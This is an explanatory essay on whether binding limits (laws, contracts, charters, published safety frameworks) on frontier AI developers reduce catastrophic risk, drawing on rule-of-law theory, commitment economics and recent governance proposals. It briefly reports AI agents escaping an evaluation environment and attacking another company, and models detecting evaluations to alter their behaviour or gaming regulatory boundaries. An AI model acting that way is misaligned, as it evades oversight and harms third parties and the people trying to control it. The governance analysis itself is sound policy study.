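# Whether binding limits on frontier AI developers reduce the risk of severe harm

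## What a binding limit on a developer is, and what it would have to achieve

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, so they set thresholds for training computation and revenue. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the New York law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

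Frontier AI developers decide largely for themselves what to train, how to test it and when to release it. A model might cause severe harm by helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or by escaping its developer's control. People who agree about those dangers disagree about whether anyone else should be able to stop a developer from going ahead, and whether that would help. Much depends on which of the developer's decisions the limit applies to.

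### Four decisions, and who can overrule them

A developer starts a training run, lets its own staff and systems use the resulting model, releases it to customers, and then keeps it in service or withdraws it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes nearly the same sequence (research, internal deployment, external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the results. The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has a Safety and Security Committee that ranks above the advisory group.

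Outsiders have the least say over training runs. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an essay that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety progress fell short, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. Anthropic chose the delay, its length and the test for ending it, and could have chosen to start on time. In the same essay, Amodei asked for a law that would block training or deployment past certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

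Internal use, which means running a model inside the developer's organisation, including in training and testing, can do damage even if the model is never released. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's board committee has authority to oversee safety practices in development as well as deployment, but an advocacy coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring could not establish whether the committee played any part in the decisions that led up to the attack (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

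Releases face stronger checks, at least at OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company allows its safety committee to halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. SecurityWeek quoted the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, describing this power more mildly, as an ability to "request delays". He later testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback.

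The federal government has also intervened in model releases, though the extent is disputed. CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) relied on two unnamed people for the claim in its title. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, but the administration did ask OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6.

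Keeping a model in service is the only developer decision that an American authority has plainly overruled. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The suspension covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. Anthropic complied, but objected that nobody had shown it evidence of a broad way around the models' safeguards. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the department lifted the restrictions.

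Outsiders therefore have the most power at the end of the sequence and almost none at the start. Three bills in Congress, all still proposals in early December 2026, would change that to differing degrees. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would let the government block dangerous models, and one, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. The act would also let a federal testing body cap how fast capabilities grow.

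### Discretion, limits and triggers

Discretion is the freedom to choose what to do without answering to anyone who can overturn the choice. It can be used cautiously, as it was in Anthropic's six-week delay.

A developer can explain its decisions at length without losing any discretion over them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which has three conditions: others can observe the conduct (information), a competent body can demand a justification (debate), and that body can impose consequences (judgment). Published test results provide the information and a hearing before legislators provides some of the debate, but only the power to impose consequences reduces the developer's discretion. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) finds that at most laboratories an outsider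 can ask, warn or publish, but has no power to stop anything.

A restriction on a developer is binding if the developer cannot lift it alone and someone else can stop or punish a breach. The June directive meets both conditions. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several technology companies signed in September 2026, does not meet the second. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies promised internal controls and outside audits, but the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding".

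Most limits take effect only when a trigger is met, meaning a measured fact such as a test result. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability in the company's own safety rules, and that it slowed its work because of this evidence. Somebody has to decide what counts as Critical, design the test and read the result. As Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "Rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it." A developer that defines and measures its own trigger keeps much of its original freedom.

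A limit can take two quite different forms. One is an outcome limit, which forbids a result or an action. Anthropic's draft federal bill includes an outcome limit that would let the government stop the release or use of a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term threat of causing over $1 billion of damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington.

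A process duty requires a developer to take certain steps (writing, testing, publishing, reporting) without specifying what must happen as a result. For example, the RAISE Act requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, but a developer can file that report on time and keep running the model.

### How hard each form of limit is to undo

How tightly the same commitment binds a developer depends on where it is written. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish three levels: publication, contract and law. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring produced two more forms, which belong between contract and law.

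The least binding limit is a published safety framework, in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies with such frameworks. Nine of the frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for revisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, has a section on how the company updates it and approves the changes. Because a developer can revise its framework without anyone else's consent, the framework alone restrains it only through the risk of embarrassment.

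A contract's terms can change only if the other party agrees, so the contract is only as strong as that party is independent. OpenAI undertook to sign a contract giving its nonprofit's safety committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. But according to Not For Private Gain, the boards of the nonprofit and the company had the same members in September 2026 apart from Kolter, which would make the contract fairly easy to renegotiate. An outside supervisor with a contractual right to stop a training run would be much harder to renegotiate with. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose such a supervisor, but they could not find a laboratory that had described this kind of arrangement.

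The next kind of limit is the corporate charter, which a company cannot change quietly because doing so ordinarily takes a shareholder vote and a public filing. OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. The company needs the nonprofit's prior written approval to amend the article that states the mission. Still, everyone whose consent is needed for these changes is an insider of some kind.

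An undertaking to a public official involves someone with no stake in the company. OpenAI's memorandum ends only if both the company and the California Attorney General agree in writing, and disputes over it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Those terms are a real improvement, but the memorandum's limits on what OpenAI can do are weaker. The nonprofit must give the Attorney General advance notice before it materially changes the safety committee's authority, and 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission. The memorandum gives the Attorney General no express veto over either change. Delaware's Attorney General also gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Notice gives an official time to object or go to court, but it is weaker than requiring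 the official's consent.

Statute is the hardest kind of limit for a developer to change, since the developer can only lobby the legislature, but a limit's legal form doesn't determine how strict it is. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they write, so the duty to comply is permanent, but developers can edit the frameworks themselves.

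### Predictable conduct, less harm, and no catastrophe

Advocates of binding limits tend to make three claims at once. The first is that limits make developers' conduct more predictable, so that rivals, customers and the public can tell in advance what a company will do after a bad test result. The second is that limits lower expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The third and most ambitious is that limits rule out the worst outcomes altogether.

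A bad rule can be predictable without achieving anything else. In late 2026 OpenAI suggested basing industry-wide capability limits on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next stretch of text, and a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

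A law could drop the other evaluations and ban the release of any model with a perplexity below a fixed value. Even if inspectors could check the scores, developers would keep each new model just above that value and get extra capability from reasoning techniques instead. Their behavior would be predictable and every release would be lawful, but the models would grow more dangerous at much the same rate as before.

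A limit can also reduce risk while making conduct less predictable. The June directive may have reduced the risk of misuse for three weeks, if the government's worry about the safeguards was sound. But it made conduct less predictable, because Anthropic's customers lost a product overnight and could not have guessed when it would return.

Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Predictability can be tested by comparing what a developer did with what the rule required. A reduction in expected harm is much harder to test, because that requires estimating what would have happened without the limit. A single catastrophe would refute the claim that a limit excludes catastrophe, but no number of years without one can prove it.

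### How much risk a limit could remove

A small formula helps to keep expected harm and exclusion apart. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers in it are invented:

**share of risk removed = coverage × trigger accuracy × compliance, less displacement**

Coverage is the share of total risk that comes from developers and decisions the limit applies to. Trigger accuracy is the share of that covered risk for which the limit is triggered in time. Compliance is the share of the triggered risk for which the developer then does what the limit requires. This generously assumes that complying prevents the harm. Displacement is avoided risk that reappears elsewhere because a developer not bound by the limit does what the bound developer may not.

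Suppose a limit covers 60% of the risk, its trigger catches 70% of what it covers, and the developer complies in 80% of what the trigger catches. The limit would then remove 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 33.6% of the risk. If rivals reintroduce a quarter of the avoided risk, the reduction drops to 25.2%, and a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe becomes about 0.75%. Over ten years, the chance would fall from roughly 9.6% to roughly 7.2%, which would be well worth having, although most of the risk would remain.

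| Case | Coverage | Trigger accuracy | Compliance | Displacement | Risk removed | What is left of a 1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No displacement | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 33.6% | 0.66% |
| A quarter returns through rivals | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 25% | 25.2% | 0.75% |
| The same, with weaker compliance in dangerous cases | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 25% | 15.8% | 0.84% |
| Nearly perfect limit | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 85.7% | 0.14% |
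| Exclusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Multiplying the averages assumes that the factors are independent, meaning that the trigger works as well and the developer complies as readily in the most dangerous cases as in ordinary ones. This may not hold. Rost notes that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, which suggests that tests may be least reliable on the most capable models. Developers also have most to gain from ignoring a limit when the model it blocks is far ahead of its rivals. The third row of the table shows the result if compliance averages 80% overall but only 50% where the risk is concentrated. The correlation could also run the other way, if the developers who pose most of the risk happened to be the careful ones.

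Displacement can exceed 100%. If a limit gives the lead to a developer with much worse precautions, it may add more risk than it removes, even if its triggers are flawless and compliance is complete.

Exclusion requires all three factors to equal 1 and displacement to equal 0. A limit that scores 95% on each factor, which is better than anyone could reasonably hope for, still leaves about a seventh of the risk. A narrower exclusion is possible, because a court order can keep one company from selling one model. But ruling out the catastrophe itself would require the same certainty about every developer able to cause it.

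## The case for binding limits: fixed rules, predictable conduct and promises that hold

Advocates can argue for binding limits even if they believe frontier developers are careful and honest. Their case rests on older work by legal philosophers, who explained why others can't plan when power is exercised case by case, and by economists, who explained why people break sincere promises when they remain free to change course.

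### What the rule of law requires

The rule of law is the ideal that people with power exercise it under general, public and stable rules, which others can hold them to. Ancient Greek writers asked whether it was better to be ruled by the best man or the best laws, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016). In 1689, John Locke objected to government by "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees". An earlier edition of the same entry explains that "arbitrary" here meant unpredictable rather than oppressive, since a ruler who makes up decrees as he goes can't give notice of them. Locke thought that people without settled law would suffer from one another's unpredictable judgments even if they all reasoned as carefully as they could.

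That worry also applies to AI. Two conscientious safety teams could reach opposite decisions from the same alarming test result, and a rival or customer who depends on the decision could not predict it.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic modern statement of the case for fixed rules in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He wrote that government should follow "rules fixed and announced before-hand", so that people can foresee how it will use its coercive powers and plan their lives accordingly. He valued this predictability because it made people free. Someone who knows a general rule can use it for their own purposes, as they would a law of nature, without depending on anyone's goodwill. The state may still act, as long as people can predict what it will do. By the 1970s Hayek had come to doubt that written rules were the best way to achieve this. He thought that making judges apply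 written rules would not necessarily make their decisions more predictable, and he preferred principles that courts work out over many cases.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller turned the ideal into eight conditions in *The Morality of Law* (1964). The table lists them, with invented examples of how a rule for AI developers could fail each one.

| Fuller's condition | How a rule for AI developers could fail it |
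|---|---|
| General | It names one company instead of a class of developers |
| Public | Officials keep the release threshold secret |
| Prospective | It punishes a release that was lawful at the time |
| Clear | It demands "adequate" safeguards and nobody defines the word |
| Coherent | One clause requires developers to publish results that another clause forbids them to disclose |
| Practicable | It requires proof that a model has no dangerous capability at all |
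| Stable | The threshold moves every few weeks |
| Congruent with official action | The regulator waives the threshold for a favoured company |

All eight conditions matter for predictability, because people cannot guide their conduct by a rule that they cannot find, understand or obey, or that officials ignore. The practicability condition is especially hard to meet for AI. As Rost points out, evaluations can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, so a workable rule has to depend on what testers observe.

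A developer's own safety framework can do well on much of Fuller's list, since it is usually public and forward-looking and may be quite clear. It does badly on stability, because the developer can rewrite it, and on congruence, because the developer also decides whether to apply it. But Fuller accepted that some kinds of administration call for managerial direction rather than general rules, and we can't tell from his list whether AI development is one of them.

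Joseph Raz's 1977 essay *The Rule of Law and its Virtue* starts from the idea that law must be able to guide the behaviour of the people subject to it. From this he derived a list much like Fuller's, and he added independent judges, access to the courts, and limits on the discretion of enforcement agencies to support it. Raz valued predictability because people need it to plan their lives, and he thought that respecting human dignity includes treating people as capable of planning.

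Raz also accepted that officials must issue many orders about particular cases, provided they do so under "open and relatively stable general rules". Any regulator of frontier AI will have to make decisions about individual models. An order stopping one release can fit Raz's ideal if a standing rule already sets out when officials may issue such orders.

### Why sincere promises break

A clear, public rule is little use if the party that made it abandons it under pressure. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that this can happen without bad faith. They called a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan at the outset but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out, even though events have gone as expected.

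One of their examples concerns houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But if people build anyway, its best choice is then to protect them. People foresee this and build, so the government pays for dams and levees it had sincerely meant not to fund.

A developer's promise to pause can fail in the same way. Suppose (all the figures are invented) that a developer promises to pause work on any model that fails a certain safety test. The promise earns it $5bn through customers' trust, easier hiring and political goodwill. A pause would cost $10bn, but the developer thinks there is only a 20% chance it will ever need one. The expected cost is therefore $2bn, so the promise is worth making.

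Then a model fails the test. Pausing would cost the developer $10bn, while breaking the promise would cost it $3bn in lost trust, so it saves $7bn by breaking the promise. The developer knew from the start that there was a one-in-five chance of facing this choice.

An outside penalty changes the decision only if it is large enough. Let C be the cost of pausing, T the trust lost by breaking the promise, F the fine, and p the probability that the developer has to pay it. A developer that weighs only expected costs will keep its promise if

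**T + p × F > C, or equivalently F > (C − T) / p**

If C is $10bn and T is $3bn, the expected penalty must exceed $7bn. A fine of just over $7bn is enough if punishment is certain, but if punishment is only 50% likely, the fine must exceed $14bn.

Much of the cost of pausing, however, comes from rivals who carry on. Suppose $6bn of the $10bn is business the developer would lose to them. If the same limit also stops the rivals, pausing costs only $4bn and the necessary fine falls sharply.

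| Chance of punishment | Fine must exceed, if only this developer has to pause | Fine must exceed, if rivals have to pause too |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $7bn | $1bn |
| 50% | $14bn | $2bn |
| 25% | $28bn | $4bn |
| 10% | $70bn | $10bn |

The best economic argument for a general law over separate promises is that each developer loses much less by keeping its word when the others must keep theirs. A law that covers most developers can also work with fines that a legislature might conceivably pass.

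The developer itself may gain from the law. Customers and politicians who have done the same calculation will see that an unenforceable promise won't hold when it is needed, so they won't give the developer $5bn for it. An enforceable promise is worth $3bn to the developer, after allowing for the chance that it has to pause.

The formula also shows a weakness of fines. A developer with a model far ahead of its rivals might lose $20bn by pausing. To deter it, a fine would have to exceed $17bn, or $34bn if punishment is 50% likely. A fixed fine therefore deters least when the developer has most to gain from going ahead. A power to stop the training run or the release avoids this problem, because the developer cannot choose to pay the fine and proceed.

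Kydland and Prescott's argument covers only some changes of mind. It applies when a developer abandons a pause because rivals are catching up, which anyone could have predicted when the developer made the promise. If a developer instead discovers that its safety test measures the wrong thing, holding it to the old test helps nobody. Outsiders will often struggle to tell the two cases apart, since a developer can describe either change as a response to something it learned.

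The two economists recommended simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them, and procedures that made the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested that new rules might take effect only after two years. That delay might suit monetary policy, but frontier developers go through several generations of models in two years, and a rule that slow to change could keep requiring a test that was no longer useful.

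### How a king became a better borrower

The best-known historical evidence that limits can make a powerful party's promises believable comes from seventeenth-century England, which Douglass North and Barry Weingast studied in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). The Stuart kings forced subjects to lend them money and repaid it late or not at all. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million he owed to bankers. Lenders had little hope in court, because the king could dismiss judges who displeased him.

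In 1688 Parliament's allies drove out James II, and Parliament put William and Mary on the throne. The new monarchs knew that they could be removed too. From then on the Crown could not raise taxes without Parliament, which also supervised spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will.

North and Weingast found the effect in the government's accounts. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. On their reading, the Crown could borrow more because it was no longer free to default.

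The main challenge to this reading is timing. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and political instability. They concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. Gregory Clark (1996) had already found no break around 1688 in returns on English land and other private assets, which suggests that private property was secure well before then.

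Neither finding shows the new limits were useless. The growth in lending still needs an explanation, although a long war with France gave the government an urgent reason to borrow. But the findings do make it less likely that a limit earns trust as soon as a legislature passes it. Rivals and foreign governments might not believe a new AI law would hold until they had seen it survive a crisis, and the dangerous decisions may come before then.

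The comparison is also weaker because the Crown's lenders wanted it to keep its promises and it needed their money, whereas investors in a frontier developer may well prefer it to break a promise to pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that investors in AI are betting on speed, so they will not let the companies slow down. Members of the public have the most to lose from a broken safety promise, but they have no loan to withhold. Some other body has to hold developers to their promises to the public, as Parliament held the Crown to its promises to lenders.

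### Restraining companies with a doctrine made for states

An opponent can fairly reply that the rule of law was meant to restrain kings and officials, and that companies are neither. Raz's early work supports this objection. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, he called the rule of law "essentially a negative value" that guards against dangers the law itself creates. Private persons are also usually presumed free to do anything the law does not forbid, whereas many theorists hold that officials may act only with legal authority. A company has no police force or power to tax, and its customers can leave.

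It is true that the rule of law does not require a developer to run itself like a small state, with published rules for every decision. But the ideal has never been only about governments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it also requires legal institutions to protect ordinary people from abuses of both public and private power. Hayek wanted general rules partly to protect people from one another, and Locke's complaint about unpredictable judgment was first about private individuals living without a government. Customers can leave a developer, but most of the people an engineered disease would kill would never have been customers.

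Another tradition in political theory deals with private power more directly. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. The standard illustration is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a cruel order, but the slave's safety still depends on the master's mood, and the slave can do nothing about it. On this view, a developer that voluntarily delays a risky model is like the kind master, because the delay makes people safer for now but leaves them just as dependent on the developer's next decision.

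Rost uses Pettit's idea to assess six arrangements for governing AI, including nuclear inspection, which serves only as a possible model. He asks whether people can challenge, review and override the decisions that affect them. Only frontier developers' voluntary commitments receive the lowest rating, "failing", because developers revise them on their own and the people affected have no way to contest developers' deployment decisions.

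Four of the other arrangements are rated "strained". The EU's AI Act is one of them because civil society groups cannot get the data and documents they would need to audit high-risk systems independently. The Act is binding law, so statute alone evidently doesn't prevent domination. The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI gets the highest rating, "adequate", because doctors may disregard a device's recommendation and patients can seek another diagnosis.

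Rost thinks that frontier AI could borrow one of the agency's methods. A manufacturer can agree in advance on a range of changes it may make to a device without fresh approval, and any change outside that range goes back to the regulator. A frontier developer could fix its capability thresholds and test methods beforehand, and any departure from them would involve a regulator. This would leave the developer some room to learn but prevent it from changing its promise alone. Rost concedes that the method would fail against a model that can recognise the boundaries and game them.

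His ratings are one analyst's judgments, which he offers as hypotheses for others to test. The voluntary commitments combine the weakest institutions in his sample with the most capable systems, so he can't tell which explains their low ratings. Domination depends on who holds power, whatever they do with it, so a developer could dominate the public for years without hurting anyone. Pettit's argument therefore gives a reason to want outside control, but it cannot show that such control would reduce expected harm.

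### A stop in someone else's hands

Outsiders can sometimes exercise control without matching the developer's expertise. As Rost notes, a regulator can order that a system be shut down without understanding its internal architecture. Rosenbacke and colleagues build their main proposal around this kind of power. By their definition, control exists only when identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt the action in time to change the outcome.

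Rosenbacke and colleagues take the bank supervisor as their model. The bank does not pay the supervisor, who can ask questions, then issue warnings and orders, and ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. The researchers welcome Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but point out that the evaluators would have none of the supervisor's other advantages.

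They would give an independent team inside each frontier developer the authority to stop a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computation
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, meaning a sealed test environment

All participating developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to pay the team. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the developer's board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to order a stop would not report to the chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss them.

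Writing the list in advance directly addresses time inconsistency. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it with the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices move too far too fast. The exchange sets the threshold in calm conditions so that nobody has to choose it in a panic. A developer that had agreed to such a list would no longer be weighing the $10bn cost of a pause against $3bn of lost trust on the day of the bad result.

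The contract that creates the stop is the weak point. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a developer facing a stop that puts years of work at stake could withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. If it can leave, its original incentive to avoid stopping returns, because it would lose some trust by leaving but bear the full loss from the pause by staying. They suggest that the stops on training and release should take effect only once an agreed number of developers have signed, as some treaties do, and that investors, insurers and cloud providers should do business only with developers that accept supervision. They still expect lasting oversight to need a statute.

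Regulators can also fail to use their powers. The Swiss financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but never took its strongest step. In 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want evidence that someone has used or tested a stop before they count it as real.

For now they ask developers only to publish who holds each power, what the developer has decided, and how long each model took to build and check, and none of this is binding. They acknowledge that the governance theories they draw on don't show that their measures would work, and disclose that three of the four authors develop tools for reviewing such decisions.

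Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, would go straight to legislation. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI claims that no existing law requires developers' safety practices to adequately address the risks of frontier AI, and accuses each of the three leading developers of walking back or working around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI's minimum conditions for a federal law include mandatory standards set by government, independent checks on compliance, and what it calls a rules-based approach to deployment. By this it means a fair and clearly defined procedure for restricting, pausing or prohibiting a model when its developer violates clear standards or the model poses substantial risks to public safety.

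ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* sets out the details of such a law. Each developer would publish a safety framework that met federal minimum standards and stated the conditions for stopping development or deployment. The standards would cover internal use as well as public release. If someone disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt until the dispute was resolved. This would give the advantage to those who object, whereas it usually lies with those who want to proceed. The rule's effect would depend heavily on who could raise a dispute and how quickly disputes were settled.

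The regulator would revise the standards on a fixed cycle, but no revision could lower the public's margin of safety. This is a commitment device in Kydland and Prescott's sense, and it would restrain the regulator as well as the developers. The regulator could still relax technical requirements as safety research improved. But the margin is difficult to measure. If nobody knows how much safety a requirement adds, the regulator can't tell whether replacing it would lower the margin, and may keep outdated requirements out of caution.

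Named senior officials could issue an emergency order, effective immediately, for dangers that the standards missed. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI presents this as a replacement for the Trump administration's ad hoc interventions, which it says rest on unspecified criteria.

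By Fuller's criteria, the blueprint improves on voluntary frameworks in stability, because developers could not rewrite the standards, and in congruence, because government examiners would check developers' conduct. It does less well on clarity, because its central requirement is adequacy and the regulator would decide what that means in each cycle. Developers would know when the rules could change and who would change them, but not yet what they would have to do to comply.

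### Predictable rules that serve bad ends

Raz also raised the most serious objection to resting the case on predictability. *Lost Virtue* (2018) recalls his comparison of compliance with the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which serves bad ends as well as good ones. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had made a similar complaint about Fuller's conditions, which he regarded as principles for making legislation effective, and only as moral as the legislation's purpose. For instance, a ban on models with low perplexity scores could be general, public, clear and stable while still allowing developers to release increasingly dangerous models.

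Fuller's partial answer was that coherence and goodness go together more readily than coherence and evil, and that even the worst governments hesitate to write cruelty into law. A legislature might similarly hesitate to publish a rule that openly allowed the release of a model known to help people build biological weapons. But Fuller treated the connection as tentative, and a perplexity ban doesn't look wicked when written down and may even look responsible.

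Raz later moved some way towards his critics. *The Law's Own Virtue* (2019) argues that the rule of law tends to secure a government that acts with the manifest intention of serving the people it governs. This account would count against a law that legislators wrote purely to benefit developers. But Raz added that honest mistakes about what serves people do not violate the rule of law. A legislature that sincerely chose the wrong safety test would therefore satisfy even his later account, although dangerous models would still pass the test.

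Advocates of binding limits should therefore concede that predictability alone does not rule out any dangerous conduct, but they can still claim that a good limit needs it. Courts and rivals can recognise a breach only if they know what the rule required, and the fines in the worked example deter a developer only if it expects someone to notice a breach. The protection has to come from what the rule forbids, so the outcome limit and the trigger must match the real danger.

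## The case for leaving decisions to the developer's judgement

Opponents of fixed limits doubt that anyone can write a trigger that matches the real danger. They can accept that the dangers are serious and that developers have faults. But they argue that the people working on a new model learn things about it that no legislator could have foreseen, so a rule written in advance will sometimes require or allow the wrong decision. For example, a law that applied only after a confirmed test result would not have required OpenAI to slow its work on Astra in August 2026, when the evidence was still preliminary.

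### Speed and the people in charge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues that fast progress will force societies to rely on judgement. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In the fastest scenarios, AI systems would go from human ability to well beyond it before officials could draft and vet a regulation. Many decisions would also involve unique or highly technical questions that no general rule fits. Bostrom compares the situation to a military campaign, which nobody can manage by issuing regulatory codes, so field commanders have to use their own judgement. He concludes that much of AI development will require "executive discretion by competent decision-makers".

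He concedes that the faster events move, the more the outcome depends on the values and competence of the people who hold key posts. An advocate of binding limits would raise the same point as an objection, since the public's safety would then depend on who happened to be in charge, much as the safety of Pettit's slave depends on the master's mood.

Bostrom's remedy is for the government to work unusually closely with the developer. The developer might meet regularly with a task force of technical experts and senior officials, perhaps joined by congressional leaders and the president when the stakes are high. The government could also place representatives inside the company or set up a board to monitor it continuously. At the extreme, they could form a public-private partnership. Officials who had followed a model for months could respond to a bad result without first having to learn about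 the model. Others would give a similar role to private auditors or insurers.

But the developer would keep its discretion unless those officials could overrule it, and being close to the developer could make them less willing to do so. In one version of Bostrom's plan, the government subsidizes a single leading company and obstructs its competitors. Officials who had based national policy on that company's success might be slow to stop it.

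Under Bostrom's model, developers are still subject to government control. The government can block products it considers unsafe and halt work on more advanced models until the company meets safety standards. He claims only that a system relying entirely on ordinary regulation would fall behind. His military comparison fits this well, because field commanders can be dismissed by their superiors and may never give certain orders.

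Speed is also less of a problem when a rule already exists. A limit that a legislature passed in calm conditions applies on the day the test result comes in, with no drafting or vetting, but it may be out of date by then.

### Settling the content beforehand or afterwards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is an economic analysis of how much of a law's content to settle in advance. It defines a rule as a law whose content lawmakers fix before people act, and a standard as one whose content a court or regulator settles afterwards, when judging what they did. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and "drive safely" is a standard. For AI, a rule might forbid the release of any model that scores above a certain mark on a virology test, while a standard might require developers to take reasonable care not to help anyone build a biological weapon.

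Rules usually take more effort to write than standards, because somebody has to work out the right answers in advance. Standards usually take more effort to apply, because each developer has to work out what it must do to comply, and each court then has to work it out again. So a rule is worth the extra effort when many decisions raise the same question.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a detailed testing rule costs $20m to write and $1m each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $2m to write and $4m each time. The rule is cheaper overall if the number of decisions exceeds

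**(20 − 2) / (4 − 1) = 6**

If the rule stays useful for three years, it has to apply to only a little over two decisions a year to be worth its cost, but if it goes out of date in six months, it has to apply to more than twelve. Frontier AI has few developers and its tests change fast, so standards look attractive on cost alone.

But these sums are tiny compared with the harms at issue, and the effect on conduct matters more. Kaplow also argues that when people can cheaply work out how a rule applies to their plans, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is settled only after they have acted. A large developer can pay lawyers to predict how a court would read a standard, but if the prediction is wrong and an epidemic results, the court will rule too late to prevent it.

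A standard is very different from leaving the decision to the developer, because someone else judges the developer's conduct and can punish it. Kaplow's analysis gives a reason for preferring flexible law in some conditions, but not for having no law at all.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply a similar distinction to frontier AI. They accept that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but warn that such rules can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting with high-level principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, while regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply. Under their proposal, governments would urgently build up their own capacity, and the law would probably become more rule-based over time.

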